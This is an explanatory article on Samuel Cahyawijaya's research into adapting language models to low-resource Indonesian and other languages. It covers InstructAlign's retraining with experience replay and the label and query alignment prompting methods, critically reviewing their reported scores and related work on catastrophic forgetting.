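# Samuel Cahyawijaya on InstructAlign and in-context learning for low-resource languages

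## The problem and Cahyawijaya's two approaches

Samuel Cahyawijaya is a computer scientist who works on language models for languages with little digital text, especially those of Indonesia and the rest of Southeast Asia. Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. They tend to handle a language well only if their training text included a lot of it, which is not the case for most of the world's languages. During his doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), Cahyawijaya tried two ways to address this shortage. In *InstructAlign* (2023), Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues retrained an existing model on a small set of translated sentences. In *LLMs Are Few-Shot In-Context Low-Resource Language Learners* (2024), Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Fung left the model unchanged and put helpful information in the prompt, the text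 that the model receives along with the question.

Cahyawijaya's website lists a computer science degree from the Bandung Institute of Technology in 2014, two Indonesian startups and several data science jobs before he moved to HKUST in 2019. He and his colleagues started IndoNLP, a research community that has built test sets and text collections for Indonesian languages since 2020. He later tested his own methods on some of these, such as the sentiment dataset NusaX. Pascale Fung supervised his doctorate and co-wrote both papers. Holy Lovenia also co-wrote both, the first while at HKUST and the second after moving to AI Singapore, a national research programme. His thesis, *LLM for Everyone* (Cahyawijaya, 2024), presents the two methods together in one chapter.

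By January 2025 he had moved to Cohere, a company that builds language models, which *NusaDialogue* (Purwarianti, Adhista and colleagues, 2025) lists as his affiliation. Later that year he co-authored *Command-A-Translate*, the paper on Cohere's translation model. His research has since expanded to models that handle images as well as text. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026) is about adapting such models to particular regions.

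### Why models cover so few languages

BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, covers 46 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Cahyawijaya and colleagues use it as their main example in the InstructAlign paper. They list a strange mixture of languages that it leaves out, including German, Japanese, Korean and Russian as well as Javanese, Sundanese, Amharic and Lao. Cahyawijaya had some inside knowledge of BLOOM, since the papers on his Hugging Face profile include the one that introduced it.

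Those omissions do not all have the same cause. German and Japanese text is plentiful, so BLOOM's builders could have included both. Javanese has millions of speakers but very little text on the web. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for much of their training text. Indonesian, the national language, makes up more than 1% of the archive, while Javanese, the largest regional language, makes up less than 0.1%.

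Researchers call a language like Javanese low-resource because it has little digital text or labelled data, regardless of how many people speak it. Cahyawijaya's thesis mostly uses "underrepresented" instead. The boundary is loose. The same 2026 paper puts Bengali in the middle group when it sorts languages by web share and in the low group when it follows an existing safety benchmark. Wherever the boundary is drawn, many Southeast Asian languages are low-resource. SEACrowd, a data collection project that Cahyawijaya co-authored, counts over 1,300 indigenous languages in the region, among 671 million people.

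Adding every language to the training mix can hurt a model's performance, even where some text exists, because the languages must share its fixed capacity. In his thesis, Cahyawijaya describes this effect in XLM-R, an earlier multilingual model. Adding languages at first improved its performance on low-resource ones, but adding more eventually lowered its performance overall. This is called the curse of multilinguality, and it is weaker in larger models. Similarly, according to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), Cohere's Aya team went from 101 languages to 23 after finding that covering more languages reduced quality.

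As a result, language models worked poorly for speakers of the smaller languages. Cahyawijaya and colleagues' prompting paper describes a 2023 test on 12 low-resource languages in which language models struggled to beat older, classical machine learning methods.

### Instruction tuning and what it puts at risk

What a language model has learned sits in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it (also called parameters), of which BLOOM's smallest version has 560 million. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

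L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens (the pieces the text is cut into), and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A language that makes up less than a thousandth of the text supplies less than a thousandth of the terms in the sum, so it has very little influence on the final weights.

A model trained only in this way continues text. To make it carry out requests, developers add a second stage, instruction tuning, in which they train it further on tasks phrased as instructions. Cahyawijaya's thesis gives an English–Indonesian example, in which the input X is "Hello world, good morning!" and the desired output Y is its Indonesian translation. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to produce Y from X, while instruction tuning first wraps X in a request for the translation, I(X), and trains the model to produce Y from that. Developers write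 several wordings for each task and mix many tasks together. After enough of this training, the model can also do tasks it never trained on when given only an instruction, which researchers call zero-shot use. BLOOMZ, the model that Cahyawijaya's team retrained for InstructAlign, is BLOOM after instruction tuning.

That general ability is easy to damage. Training BLOOMZ on Javanese text changes the same weights that hold its English and its ability to follow instructions, and nothing in the Javanese data penalises the loss of either. The model gets worse at what it could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Cahyawijaya and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Yong and others, who continued training an instruction-tuned model on plain text in the new language. This method had worked on ordinary models, but the instruction-tuned model lost its capacity for general tasks. Adapters,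 small extra modules that leave the original weights unchanged, also caused losses. InstructAlign relies on experience replay, a standard remedy for forgetting that mixes stored examples from the earlier training into the new training.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning avoids the danger because it involves no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A user who wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative can put three correctly labeled reviews in the prompt and have the model label a fourth. The model doesn't retain what it learned from those examples when the next prompt begins.

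Examples are hard to find for a low-resource language, since labelled Javanese reviews are scarce too. Cross-lingual in-context learning takes the examples from another language, usually English, and leaves only the question in Javanese. These examples can still show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take, but they don't directly help it understand the Javanese sentence. A simpler alternative, translate-test, runs the question through a machine translation system and has the model answer it in English. Cahyawijaya and colleagues concede at the outset that cross-lingual examples had so far failed to match translate-test, most noticeably in low-resource languages.

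### What "alignment" means in this work

Both methods rely on cross-lingual alignment, which means getting a model to treat sentences in two languages alike when they have the same meaning. The "Align" in InstructAlign refers to this rather than to aligning AI with human values, the more common meaning of the word in discussions of AI safety. Cahyawijaya covers both subjects in his thesis. He discusses value alignment under its own heading, as the training that fits a model's answers to human preferences, and devotes a separate chapter to measuring the cultural values in models' answers.

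The cross-lingual sense of "alignment" is also the older one in this field. Around 1990, machine translation researchers used the term for matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. Later work aligned vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. If xᵢ is the vector of an English word and yᵢ is the vector of its Indonesian counterpart, one can look for a single matrix W that minimizes the sum of the distances ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖. The same W then maps the whole English vocabulary onto the Indonesian one. This works to the extent that the two sets of vectors have a similar shape, which they often do not for distant languages.

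In the InstructAlign paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues state the aim for whole sentences. Given a sentence x and its translation y, they want a function f, with weights θ, for which f(x, θ) = f(y, θ). No model meets this ideal exactly, but the closer a model comes, the more of its English abilities should carry over to Javanese without anyone having to teach it each task again.

### Change the weights or change the prompt

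InstructAlign pursues this aim by changing the model's weights. The team turns translated sentence pairs into instructions and trains the model on them together with replayed old data. The new model needs no special prompt, but this approach requires a training run and access to the weights, and it carries some risk of forgetting. The later paper changes the prompt instead, adding either translations of the answer labels (label alignment) or translated sentences that resemble the question (query alignment). The model forgets nothing because its weights don't change, but the prompt for every question must include this added text, and the model must already know enough of the language to use it.

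Cahyawijaya and colleagues justify moving from the first approach to the second by arguing that repeated weight updates require huge amounts of computing power, particularly for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Both teams worked with far smaller models, each using a single consumer graphics card of the same type, with 24 gigabytes of memory. They retrained models of up to 1.1 billion parameters for InstructAlign and prompted models of around 7 billion for the later paper. The second approach did save computing power at this scale, since the same type of card could handle a model about seven times larger, but the argument about the very largest models is an extrapolation.

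### His stated reasons

Both papers have ethics statements whose main theme is inclusion. In the InstructAlign statement, Cahyawijaya and colleagues say their goal is to promote linguistic diversity, and they call for more work with the communities that speak low-resource languages "to ensure that their voices are heard". Their own experiment used existing datasets and included no such work. Speakers have a larger part in Cahyawijaya's dataset projects. Purwarianti and colleagues had 73 native speakers annotate dialogues in Minangkabau, Balinese and Buginese, and Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, recruited contributors from across Southeast Asia to collect culturally relevant images.

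The second statement is more practical. Cahyawijaya and colleagues present prompting as a workable option for languages that have neither a body of text to train on nor a machine translation system. This is a sensible use for prompting, but their experiments test it only indirectly. They wanted to compare prompting with translation, so they used only languages supported by NLLB, Meta's translation system. Languages with no translation system are likely to be harder.

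In his thesis, Cahyawijaya asks more broadly whether multilingual models serve languages equally, whether they represent diverse cultural values, and how to improve them on both counts without harming their existing abilities. He connects the work to cultural preservation and language revitalisation. He acknowledges that the focus on Indonesia's Austronesian languages is a limitation and that the alignment methods mainly concern understanding text rather than producing it.

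### How to read a weighted F1 score

These experiments measure understanding through classification. The model reads a text, and the researchers take the permitted label to which it assigns the highest probability. This method always produces an answer, so even a model that cannot read Javanese at all gets a score, and readers need to know what score to expect from such a model.

Both papers report weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100. Each class gets its own F1, calculated from precision and recall. For the class "positive", precision is the share of the model's "positive" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of positive texts that the model labelled positive. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 values for all classes, weighted by class size.

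Suppose a test set has 100 positive, 100 neutral and 100 negative reviews. A model that always answers "positive" finds every positive review, so its recall for that class is 1, but only a third of its answers are correct, so its precision is 1/3. Its F1 is 0.5 for the positive class and 0 for the other two, which averages to about 16.7 on a scale of 100. A model that guesses at random has precision and recall of about 1/3 in every class, so it scores about 33.3. Both models are right about a third of the time, so this difference would not show up in plain accuracy.

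The two reference points depend on the number of classes and how evenly the examples are divided among them. With k equally common classes, random guessing scores 100/k and a constant answer scores 200/(k(k + 1)). These scores are 50 and 33.3 for two classes, but 10 and 1.8 for ten. Cahyawijaya and colleagues calculated both reference points directly for the sentiment data in the InstructAlign tests. They use L1 for the languages the model already covered, here English and Indonesian, and L2 for the languages they added.

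| Strategy | Three equal classes | L1 test data | L2 test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 30.88 | 40.28 |
| Always the commonest label | 16.7 | 21.17 | 32.34 |

A score of 35 would therefore be worse than guessing on the added languages but slightly better than guessing on English and Indonesian.

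## Retraining the model: the InstructAlign experiments

InstructAlign needs only sentences in the new language paired with translations into a language the model knows, not labelled data. Cahyawijaya and colleagues presented the method in November 2023 at a workshop on Southeast Asian language processing.

### Three tasks from one sentence pair

The team wrote six English templates for each task. Suppose the pair is "The child drinks milk" and its Javanese translation, "Bocah iku ngombe susu". Using one template per task, this pair produces the first three exercises below. The fourth, which the team included for comparison, uses only the Javanese sentence.

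| Task | What the model receives | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual repair (TLM) | Context in English: The child drinks milk. Fix the following Javanese text "Bocah iku ___ susu" ensuring the meaning is equivalent with the context. | Bocah iku ngombe susu |
| Translation (MT) | Translate the following text from English to Javanese. Text: The child drinks milk. | Bocah iku ngombe susu |
| Same meaning or not (XSS) | English sentence: The child drinks milk. Javanese sentence: Bocah iku ngombe susu. Do the two sentences have the same meaning? | Yes |
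| Single-language repair (MLM) | Fix and complete the following Javanese sentence: Bocah iku ___ susu | Bocah iku ngombe susu |

In single-language repair, the Javanese for "buys" or "spills" would fill the gap as well as "ngombe" does, so the model mostly learns which Javanese words go together. In bilingual repair, the English sentence determines the missing word, and the model can predict it only by connecting "ngombe" with "drinks". If X is the English sentence and Y the Javanese one, the team masks some tokens of Y to get Ỹ, and a function h puts X and Ỹ into a template T. The training example is (h(X, Ỹ, T), Y). For translation it is (h(X, T), Y), and for XSS it is (h(X, Y, T), l), where l is the yes-or-no label.

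XSS is a classification task with fixed labels and never requires the model to write Javanese. The tests the team used afterwards were much like it, which may have given XSS an advantage.

### Replay in each batch

For experience replay, the team drew r random examples from BLOOMZ's original instruction-tuning data. Each training step uses a batch that alternates between these and the new exercises:

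B = {a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …, aₙ, bₙ}

The a's are old examples and the b's are new ones. Training uses the ordinary loss over the whole batch, so a weight change that helps with Javanese but hurts an old task raises the loss on half the examples.

With a batch size of 32 and 50,000 steps, a run uses 1.6 million examples, of which 800,000 are old. Each stored example comes up about eight times if r is 100,000 and about 800 times if r is 1,000. So r controls how varied the old half is without changing its size.

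### Data, models and tests

The new data came from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark with the same sentences in some 200 languages. The team merged its validation and test portions to get about 2,000 sentences per language pair, far fewer than earlier language-adaptation projects had used. Because the models trained on this data, nobody can use FLORES to test their translation fairly. The L2 languages were Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese, Minangkabau, Buginese, Acehnese and Banjarese. The team chose Indonesian as an L1 language, alongside English, because it is closely related to all seven.

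The team trained BLOOMZ models with 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each run used one task type, with r = 100,000. They tested each model on four datasets: NusaX and NusaTranslation for sentiment, and two from NusaParagraph for the emotion and topic of a paragraph. The models had not trained on these tasks in the L2 languages, though they may have seen them in other languages. Each score is an average over three English prompts.

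| Model | L2 average, four tests | L1 average, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-560M, unmodified | 22.18 | 61.21 |
| with MLM | 29.34 | 63.97 |
| with MT | 28.96 | 61.08 |
| with TLM | 30.11 | 64.19 |
| with XSS | 30.58 | 63.79 |
| BLOOMZ-1.1B, unmodified | 28.42 | 65.46 |
| with MLM | 31.38 | 65.13 |
| with MT | 29.91 | 62.05 |
| with TLM | 32.26 | 66.15 |
| with XSS | 32.50 | 66.29 |
| BLOOMZ-3B, unmodified | 30.94 | 69.08 |

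All the retrained models improved on L2, and XSS did best at both sizes. The 1.1-billion-parameter model with XSS beat an unmodified model almost three times its size. Cahyawijaya and colleagues summarise the improvement as 5 to 10 points of weighted F1. The smaller model's gains of 6.8 to 8.4 points fit that range, but the larger one gained only 1.5 to 4.1.

Cahyawijaya and his co-authors expect InstructAlign to follow the usual scaling laws, by which bigger models do better. The retrained 1.1B model did score higher than the retrained 560M model, but retraining improved the larger model only half as much. They acknowledge that they had the resources to test only two sizes. It is quite possible that a much larger model would gain little from retraining.

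### Two tests that measure almost nothing

The L2 averages are low because of NusaParagraph. On its emotion test, all six unmodified BLOOM and BLOOMZ models scored 2.80, whatever their size. In the appendix, five of them have identical scores in every L2 language, such as 1.19 in Buginese and 2.42 in Javanese. Models whose answers depended on the text would not have scores that matched to two decimal places. The models most likely gave every text the same label, since a label that fits about one text in eight would score roughly 2.8.

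Retraining raised the emotion score to at most 3.17 and the topic score from 5.35 to at most 6.34. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest that the model may be starting to develop the ability to classify long texts. The scores look more like those of a model that usually gives the same answer and occasionally gives a different one.

The L2 gains therefore come almost entirely from sentiment analysis. On the two sentiment datasets alone, they are about twice as large, at 16.7 points for the smaller model with XSS and 7.8 for the larger. InstructAlign clearly improved these models' sentiment classification in Indonesian local languages, but it is unknown whether it improved anything else in those languages.

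### How much of the gain comes from replay

The team also retrained the 560M model without replay. The next table compares those runs with the ones that used replay, on the sentiment tests only. Each figure in the L2 columns is the average of ten scores, one for each language in each dataset.

| BLOOMZ-560M | L2 without replay | L2 with replay | L1 without replay | L1 with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
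| Unmodified | 37.7 | – | 61.2 | – |
| MLM | 36.7 | 49.7 | 53.1 | 64.0 |
| MT | 35.4 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 61.1 |
| TLM | 45.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 64.2 |
| XSS | 44.6 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 63.8 |

Without replay, every run lost at least 7 points on English and Indonesian, a case of catastrophic forgetting. TLM and XSS still improved L2 by 7 to 8 points, while translation and single-language repair made it slightly worse. This is the paper's best evidence that the model learns from translated sentences, provided the task makes it compare them.

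With replay, the choice of task hardly matters. Single-language repair, which uses no translations, gained 12.0 points, compared with 14.9 for XSS. On the four-test average, XSS beats it by only 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. The authors find it surprising that single-language repair works so well and credit replay.

The team never trained a model on the old examples alone, which would have shown how much replay achieves by itself. BLOOMZ may simply have become better at classification in general after 800,000 more examples of following instructions. The English scores fit this explanation: the larger model with XSS rose from 57.41 to 63.78 on English NusaX. The runs without replay are also an imperfect control because, if the batch size stayed at 32, they went through the new sentences twice as often.

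Later work on a different kind of training also suggests that old data does more than protect old skills. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued training models on plain text in a new language, with and without some English mixed in. Including English made no difference to how well the models predicted text in the new language, but it was critical to their ability to do tasks in that language. Leaving it out damaged in-context learning early in training.

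Combining tasks did not help much. Without replay, TLM and XSS together scored 45.8 on L2, barely more than TLM alone, and adding translation to either one lowered the score. *Tuning LLMs with Contrastive Alignment Instructions for Machine Translation* (2024) also reports no consistent improvement from combining more than two kinds of task in experiments on BLOOMZ with languages the model had not seen.

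*LuxInstruct* (2025), a study of Luxembourgish, provides slightly stronger support for cross-lingual tasks. Instructions in another language brought the model's internal representation of Luxembourgish at least as close to those of English, French and German as instructions in Luxembourgish did. English and French worked better than German, although German is the most closely related to Luxembourgish of the three. InstructAlign's designers chose Indonesian because it is close to the L2 languages, but they did not test whether that closeness helped.

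### Languages that were not in the training data

Some of the test languages, called L3, were related to the L2 languages but did not appear in the new data. Across the retrained models, gains on L2 and gains on L3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The team takes this as a sign that what the model learns about Javanese or Minangkabau carries over to related languages such as Madurese.

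A general improvement at sentiment analysis would also produce this correlation. If the gain came mainly from learning particular languages, the L2 languages, which the model trained on, should have benefited more than the L3 languages, which it did not train on. On NusaX, the smaller model with XSS did gain more on the L2 languages, by 12.1 points to 6.9. On NusaTranslation, however, it gained 21.3 points on the three L2 languages and 22.9 on the eight L3 languages. The most plausible reading is that the model both learned particular languages and improved at sentiment analysis in general.

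The benefit of relatedness between languages also has limits. After XSS training, the smaller model scored 36.2 in Buginese, which was in the training data, and 35.3 in Toba Batak, which was not, compared with 52.7 in Banjarese. Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute the lower scores to vocabulary, since Buginese and Toba Batak share fewer words with the other languages in the dataset.

### Retention, and some numbers that disagree

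According to the paper, InstructAlign preserves the model's performance on L1 and its ability to do many tasks. The evidence is three sentiment scores, one in English and two in Indonesian. BLOOMZ covers 46 languages, and people also use such models to answer questions or summarise text, but the team did not test those tasks before and after retraining.

For the larger model with XSS, the average of these three scores rose slightly because English improved, but the score on one of the Indonesian datasets fell from 80.40 to 75.74. With translation training, the score on that dataset fell to 65.28.

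Some of the detailed results in the appendix also conflict with the main tables. In the main table, the smaller model with TLM and r = 100,000 scores 69.24 on NusaTranslation. In the appendix, its scores for the three L2 languages average 60.9, below the 66.6 listed for the same training without replay. For the larger model on NusaX, TLM and XSS score 49.25 and 49.23 in the main table but average 54.3 and 47.2 in the appendix.

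The scores in the tables above come from the paper's main tables, and the L3 figures come from appendix rows that agree with them. The large effects, such as the drop in L1 without replay, are probably reliable. The ranking of TLM and XSS is not reliable, and neither is the paper's finding that L2 scores improve steadily as r grows from 0 to 100,000.

The InstructAlign paper lists other limits. The experiments used only one model architecture, tested only replay among the known remedies for forgetting, and covered only Malayo-Polynesian languages.

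### Forgetting across 52 languages

In *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting again, this time with many more languages. They trained a model on the same task in 52 languages, one after another and without replay. The task was slot filling, or marking the parts of a command to a voice assistant, such as the date or the place. Each language had about 11,500 training examples. The main model was XLM-R, with 278 million parameters, and the team tested five language orders.

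The model averaged 75.0 F1 when it learned all the languages at once and 66.2 when it learned them in sequence. The team also tried LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it, so that an input x produces W₀x + BAx. The matrices B and A are narrow and together contain far fewer numbers than W₀. One set of corrections shared by all the languages scored 60 to 61, worse than ordinary sequential training. A separate set for each language scored 72 to 73, because learning one language could no longer overwrite another.

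Forgetting was worse for languages in non-Latin scripts, and learning them helped less with other languages. Khelli and colleagues suggest this is because the model's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, suits Latin letters better, and languages that share pieces can reinforce each other. Chinese and Japanese were the most disruptive to learn, although learning Chinese helped with Japanese.

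The authors warn that a language's place in the sequence can distort such comparisons, and they tested only one task and two models. The result still matters for InstructAlign because its Indonesian languages all appear in Latin script in these datasets, as English does. A team adding Lao or Amharic to BLOOMZ should expect more difficulty, since those languages use other scripts.

### Model size, data and the choice of test

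Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, found that forgetting depends largely on how much new data there is relative to the size of the model. With 117,000 sentence pairs, most of their models forgot little. With 54 million pairs, in Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, forgetting was severe, especially in the smaller models. This supports InstructAlign's use of a small dataset, but not its use of small models or many passes over the same sentences. Fine-tuning with LoRA caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

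They also tested cross-lingual alignment itself as a remedy. It mostly helped translation between two languages that were both in the new data but never paired with each other, and did much less for languages missing from the data. InstructAlign's L1 languages were always in the new data, as one half of each pair, so its tests could not detect harm to the other languages BLOOMZ could handle.

Measuring only one skill can be just as misleading. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) continued training Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on text in 32 languages. Its reading comprehension fell by 6.6 to 12.3 points, depending on the language family, while its translation score rose from 33.3 to 53.7 out of 100. Testing only translation would have missed the loss in comprehension. When the researchers trained a separate model for each family and froze six of the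 middle layers, comprehension stayed slightly above its original level, but freezing had mixed effects on translation.

### Replay in later projects

Other teams have since used replay with much less old data. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes adding Ukrainian to a speech recognition model for 28 languages. Training on Ukrainian alone raised the word error rate for Spanish from 4% to 90%. With 1,000 replayed samples per language, the Spanish rate was 4.8%, and the model still learned Ukrainian.

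Lopo, Sari and Herwanto (2026), in *Lius*, trained a model to translate from Indonesian into Kupang Malay, a creole of western Timor. They started from Cendol, a family of Indonesian models that Cahyawijaya helped build, and added 1,000 of Cendol's old training examples to more than 200,000 new ones. They report extensive translation results, but their evidence that the model kept its other abilities is even more limited than InstructAlign's, consisting mainly of a handful of correct answers.

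Replay also requires the old data, or something close to it. InstructAlign's team could sample BLOOMZ's instruction data, but many developers release a model's weights and keep its training data private. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, therefore added Galician, Swahili and Urdu using data in those languages only. They applied LoRA corrections only to the first and last layers, on the theory that the middle layers do work common to all languages. This gave the best overall balance between keeping old languages and learning new ones.

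Another option is to have the model generate its own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the researchers had a small Llama model generate text resembling its original training data, then replayed that text while teaching the model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. This limited the forgetting. But ordinary training on substitute text, taken from another model's public data, made the forgetting worse than no replay. The substitute text worked when the researchers instead penalised the model for departing from its original predictions on that text.

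## Changing only the prompt: label alignment and query alignment

The idea of putting translations in the prompt came from work on larger languages. In *Multilingual LLMs are Better Cross-lingual In-context Learners with Alignment*, Tanwar, Borthakur and colleagues (2023) wanted to fix a mismatch in cross-lingual prompts, where the examples are English reviews with English labels but the model must label a Spanish review in Spanish. They inserted one sentence between the examples and the question, such as "In Española bad means malo and good means bueno". Cahyawijaya and his co-authors later named this label alignment.

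The 2023 experiments used XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta with 7.5 billion parameters, with four examples in each prompt. Three datasets of product reviews and hateful posts gave 44 combinations of example language and question language. Label alignment improved F1 by 8% to 18% on average, depending on the dataset. With English examples and French Amazon reviews, F1 rose from 0.663 to 0.826, and choosing examples that resembled the question brought it to 0.858.

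Label alignment failed in German and Mandarin. With it, both languages averaged about 0.33 on the Amazon reviews, which is the score a model would get by giving every review the same label when there are two classes of equal size. Mandarin had averaged 0.46 without label alignment.

Tanwar and colleagues also gave the model false translations, telling it that "bad" means "bien" in French and "good" means "mal". The French average still rose from 0.557 to 0.647, compared with 0.758 for the correct translations, so almost half of the improvement didn't depend on the translations being right.

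### Two prompts for the same question

Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspected that label alignment would work less well in low-resource languages, because a model trained on very little text in a language would not have learned its label words either. Their alternative, query alignment, keeps the labels in English and gives the model translated sentences that resemble the question. The invented example below uses their two templates. The question is a Javanese review that means "The food is tasty and the price is low".

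| Part of the prompt | Label alignment | Query alignment |
|---|---|---|
| English examples (one of three shown) | The room was dirty. Sentiment: negative | The room was dirty. Sentiment: negative |
| Alignment text | In Javanese, negative means negatif, neutral means netral, and positive means positif. | In Javanese, The food here is very tasty means Panganan ing kene enak banget. |
| Question | Panganane enak lan regane murah. Sentiment: | Panganane enak lan regane murah. Sentiment: |
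| Permitted answers | negatif, netral, positif | negative, neutral, positive |

The label-alignment sentence is the same for every Javanese question, but query alignment needs a new search each time. The search runs over a collection of sentence pairs (sᵢ, tᵢ), where sᵢ is English and tᵢ is its Javanese translation. A separate model, a sentence encoder, turns the question q and every tᵢ into vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

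similarity(q, tᵢ) = e(q) · e(tᵢ) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(tᵢ)‖)

Here e(q) is the vector for the question. The program picks the pairs with the highest similarity and writes them into the prompt. It compares Javanese only with Javanese, so the encoder doesn't have to match sentences across languages.

The encoder does have to represent Javanese reasonably well, though. When the team checked theirs, its similarity scores were much less reliable for lower-resource languages, although counting shared words and character sequences helped. Query alignment therefore depends on a second model with the same weakness as the one it is meant to help.

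### The 2024 experiments

Cahyawijaya and colleagues presented their results in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested XGLM-7.5B and the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on 25 low-resource and 7 higher-resource languages, with and without three English examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Task | Languages | Source of the translated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NusaTranslation | Sentiment | 6 Indonesian | NusaX translations |
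| MasakhaNews | Topic of a news article | 9 African | MAFAND, a news translation dataset |
| AmericasNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 10 Indigenous American | The dataset's own development set, matched to the English originals |
| Tweet Sentiment Multilingual | Sentiment | 7 higher-resource | Tweets machine-translated into English |

The team included higher-resource languages to compare with the 2023 results, but two of the three earlier datasets were no longer available and the third covered only English and Spanish. They used tweets instead, so the study tests the same idea on different data, with three sentiment classes rather than the two in the reviews.

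The two studies also used different baselines. Tanwar and colleagues measured their main gains against prompts that switched from English to Spanish labels without explanation. Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared label alignment with prompts that used English labels throughout, so there was no mismatch to correct.

The 2023 study tested English labels throughout in a side experiment, and they did worse than label alignment in four of six languages. However, its Spanish questions ended with the Spanish heading "Clasificación:", and an English label is unlikely to follow that. The 2024 prompts were in English. This difference may partly explain why the two studies disagree about French and Spanish.

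### How often each method helped

For XGLM, Cahyawijaya and colleagues report that label alignment raised weighted F1 in 11.54% of cases, by about 5 points, and lowered it in the rest by about 20. Query alignment raised it in 56.25% of cases, by about 10 points, and lowered it in the rest by about 5. These figures imply the following average effects:

- Label alignment: 0.1154 × 5 − 0.8846 × 20 ≈ −17 points
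- Query alignment: 0.5625 × 10 − 0.4375 × 5 ≈ +3 points

The detailed scores in the appendix give slightly smaller averages, about −15 and +2. They show that the percentages represent 6 of 52 and 36 of 64 comparisons, counting each language once with examples and once without.

Label alignment's six successes are not very impressive. Two are in Nigerian Pidgin, whose topic labels in this dataset are the same as the English ones, so the added sentence only equated each label with itself, such as "business" with "business". The other four are in AmericasNLI, where the baseline was as low as it could reasonably be. Label alignment lowered XGLM's score in all seven higher-resource languages, with and without examples. It did even worse on BLOOM, where it helped in 3 of 52 comparisons.

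Label alignment lowered scores most in some of the African languages. In Igbo, XGLM scored 51.1 without examples when it could answer in English and 4.2 with label alignment, which is about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time when there are seven topics. Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute such failures to the model's weak representation of the label words. Label length may also matter, because a label made of many pieces, such as "ndoro ndoro ochichi", the Igbo label for politics, tends to get a lower total probability than a short one.

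For the Indonesian languages, the labels were the Indonesian words "negatif", "netral" and "positif", which XGLM had seen in training. Label alignment still lowered scores by about 30 points without examples, but by only 3 with them.

The next table gives the average change from adding query alignment, in points of weighted F1, calculated from the appendix scores.

| Dataset | XGLM, no examples | XGLM, three examples | BLOOM, no examples | BLOOM, three examples |
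|---|---|---|---|---|
| NusaTranslation | −4.0 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| MasakhaNews | +5.3 | −2.1 | +3.1 | −4.4 |
| AmericasNLI | +13.8 | +0.7 | +3.0 | −0.2 |
| Tweet Sentiment Multilingual | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −6.3 |

With XGLM and no examples, query alignment lowered the score in all six Indonesian languages and raised it in seven of the nine African ones. BLOOM's average gain on the African languages comes entirely from Amharic, where the score rose from 15.5 to 43.3.

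Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend query alignment mainly as a substitute for examples when no labelled data exists for the task in any language. They also suggest it could be "a perfect complement" to cross-lingual examples, but these results support that less well, because adding query alignment to prompts that already contained examples lowered both models' average scores.

### From one repeated answer to guessing

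XGLM's biggest gains were on AmericasNLI, but they are the least meaningful because they brought it at best to about the level of random guessing. The dataset has three equally common classes, so always giving the same answer scores 16.7 and guessing randomly scores about 33.3. Without examples or alignment, XGLM scored between 16.6 and 19.3 across the ten languages, which means it gave nearly every question the same label. Query alignment raised its scores to between 28.0 and 33.8.

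The translated sentences made XGLM vary its answers, but the answers were no better than guesses. Three randomly chosen English examples had the same effect, with scores from 28.9 to 34.8. These results don't show that the model understood any Aymara or Quechua.

Without AmericasNLI, query alignment helped XGLM in 19 of 44 comparisons and lowered the average score by 0.6 points. The claim that it helps more often than it hurts therefore depends on a dataset where the model never scored clearly above chance. Query alignment still did much better than label alignment, but label alignment did poorly. The results on African news topics are the paper's best evidence that query alignment can be useful.

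### Why query alignment should do better

Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by comparing their best and worst cases.

| Method | If the model makes the connection | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Query alignment | It understands the question, and does about as well as with labelled examples in the target language | It does as well as with ordinary English examples |
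| Label alignment | It understands the labels but gets no help with the question, and does as well as with ordinary English examples | It has to choose among labels it doesn't understand, and does much worse |

On this account, the worst case for query alignment equals the best case for label alignment. The right-hand column explains the Igbo results well. But the argument also implies that adding query alignment to a prompt can never lower the score. When the prompt included examples, adding it lowered XGLM's score in 18 of 32 languages and BLOOM's in 21.

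The authors recognise that added text can distract the model, but they assume that it does so equally in both methods and leave this effect out of the comparison. That assumption is hard to accept, since label alignment adds one short sentence about the labels, while query alignment adds whole sentences with their own topics and opinions.

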